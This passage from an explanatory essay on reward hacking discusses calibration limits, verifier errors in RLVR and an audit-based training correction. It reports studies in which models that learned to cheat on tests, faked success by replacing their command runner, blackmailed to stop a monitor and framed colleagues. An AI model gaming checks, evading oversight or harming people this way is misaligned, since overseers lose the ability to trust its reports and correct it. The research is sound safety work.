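It is hard to decide which questions to measure the fraction on. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may steer most of their disputes to those questions. The same can happen with a reward model. Suppose flawed proofs of the kind above make up 1% of the starting policy's answers and 60% of the trained policy's. The share of answers with a wrong human label then rises from 0.8% to 48%. Refitting the scores on new labels from the same graders wouldn't reveal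 the problem, because the scores would still match the graders' judgments.

A reader of Irving's post asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the true answers. One reply suggested having larger teams of experts spend more time on some of the questions. That would work for questions where more effort leads to better answers, and for those questions a developer could also use the experts' answers as calibration labels.

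### Rare disasters

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes low-stakes settings, where a small number of decisions can't matter much, from high-stakes ones, where a single decision can be catastrophic. In a low-stakes setting, a developer can keep checking the policy's outputs and retrain when errors turn up, because little is lost in the meantime. Practice problems in mathematics are low-stakes, but running commands on a company's servers may not be.

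Suppose the agent runs 10,000 commands a day, and one in 10,000 permanently destroys data. A reward model that scores every command 1.0 has a near-perfect calibration error and Brier score, both 0.0001, even though the company loses data about once a day.

In principle, a calibrated probability is the right input to a high-stakes decision. If a command is worth $1 and a disaster costs $1 million, the agent should run the command only if its chance of causing disaster is below one in a million. But confirming a rate that low would take millions of labelled commands, and training against the score would then change which commands the agent runs, so the confirmed rate might no longer hold.

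Prover-estimator debate has a similar limit, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Its guarantee holds on average, so it gives the prover a reason to answer nearly all questions correctly but doesn't let the judge identify the right side in every debate. For irreversible actions, restricting what the agent can do is probably more useful than improving the score.

### What the training record can't reveal

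Developers who suspect reward hacking often start with the training logs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that these logs can't, in general, reveal which accepted answers are wrong. (RLVR is short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

Suppose a verifier accepts or rejects each answer in two hypothetical worlds with the same prompts, verifier, starting policy and random choices. In one world every accepted answer is correct, and in the other some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so the policy produces the same answers and receives the same rewards and updates in both. The logs are therefore identical, so an alarm computed from them goes off in both worlds or in neither.

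Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help, because we can't tell which ones from the logs. The logs would be the same if every right answer among them were wrong and every wrong one were right. In that case, an update that was supposed to make only wrong answers rarer would instead make only right answers rarer. So no KL penalty, or any other rule that uses only the policy and its rewards, is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without losing correct answers.

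The theorem rules out guarantees, but some guesses can still succeed. For example, if a policy's whole answer is "Thought Process:", anyone can see that it is wrong, because people know things about the task that the verifier doesn't check.

Moya and colleagues also show how wrong answers can crowd out right ones even though both earn the same reward. Consider one prompt with three possible responses, each with its own parameter. One is correct, one is wrong but accepted, and one is rejected, with probabilities $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$. Under exact gradient training,

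$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G}=p_N\,(p_H-p_G).$$

If one accepted response starts out more common than another, training increases the ratio between them. Selection by score alone would keep that ratio fixed, so the theorem about calibrated scores doesn't cover even this very simple form of training.

The remedy audits some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are correct. It uses the results to estimate the direction in which moving the policy's parameters would make accepted errors more likely. It then removes the component of that direction along the reward's gradient and moves the parameters opposite to what remains. To a first approximation, this correction doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate grows, so any probability that accepted errors lose goes to correct answers.

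The researchers tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code. The verifier checked only the last two of the twelve resulting digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was enough to pass. Before reinforcement learning, they had trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. The table shows averages over five runs.

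| Training | Accepted answers audited | Accepted | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with correction | half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| GRPO with correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took only 72 audits per run on average. A simpler correction that skips the projection step ended slightly higher at every audit rate, but it learned more slowly. However, the task was easy to audit because it had one obvious exploit, which the model had already learned, and the audits were error-free. If a policy used hundreds of rare exploits, this many audits might miss most of them.

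### What calibration labels add

Calibration labels are audits too, so they contain information that the training logs lack, but a Platt fit discards most of it. Suppose the verifier accepts ten equally likely answers, and labels on similar answers show that 80% of accepted answers are correct. The developer now knows that about two of the ten are wrong, but not which of the 45 possible pairs it is.

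No update is safe for all 45 possible pairs of wrong answers. An update that lowered the combined probability of every pair would also lower the combined probability of all ten answers, and therefore of at least one possible set of eight correct answers. The theorem still applies even when the accuracy at each score is known.

Calibration labels would be more useful if they were for the current policy's answers and the developer kept those answers. The developer could then calibrate padded and ordinary answers separately, for example, or apply Moya and colleagues' correction. In their experiment, 72 labels were enough to reverse the outcome because each one changed how the policy treated a particular kind of answer. Using the same labels to lower the score of every accepted answer would have changed nothing, since that kind of shift doesn't affect GRPO.

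### When cheating spreads

An exploitable error could cause harm beyond some wrong answers if learning to cheat changes how the policy behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which had learned to cheat in the company's coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious actors. Telling the models during training that the cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, largely prevented this wider misbehavior.

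Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that only cheating could earn the reward, and it learned to cheat nearly every time. They then tested it in other situations, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and another where it could frame a human colleague for breaking securities law to expand its own role. The cheating models misbehaved more than models trained on tests that couldn't be exploited. Models trained with an inoculation prompt still learned to cheat, but in these other situations they misbehaved about as much as models that hadn't.

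Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model in advance that this kind of cheating is harmless, using about 56,000 invented documents. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't seen the documents. A model's stated view of cheating therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will affect it.

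In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families and found weaker results. Cheating was easy to produce, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One Olmo model with 7 billion parameters framed its colleague in 65% of trials, while the largest GPT-OSS model showed little increase when it learned to cheat from hints in its prompt. With a stronger KL penalty, a common safeguard against over-optimisation, the models more often left the cheating out of their reasoning, which may make it harder to spot.

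Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment*, found that cheating led to almost no broader misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of exploitable coding tasks, without first teaching the models about the exploits. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and at one point it learned to replace the program that runs its commands with a dummy that always reports success. The cheating carried over to some new tasks. But on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, both models scored about zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. The results were the same when instructions called cheating unsafe and unacceptable, although the models kept cheating.

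Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition to misbehave. They can't rule out that longer or better training would have had a larger effect. A commenter on their post says several earlier attempts to produce the spread failed and went unpublished, so the published studies may make the spread look more common than it is.

Calibration error can't measure this risk. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the tests rewarded the same cheating with and without the inoculation prompt, yet the resulting models behaved differently. Two training runs can therefore use rewards with the same calibration error, yet one model can learn much worse habits than the other.

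In most of these runs, cheating earned the full reward and became routine. A calibrated reward model might instead give an exploit a reward of 0.3, or accept it so rarely that the policy never learns it, and there may be little bad behaviour to spread. None of these studies tested this. A direct experiment would vary the reward for a known exploit from almost nothing to the full amount and run the same misalignment tests on each resulting policy.
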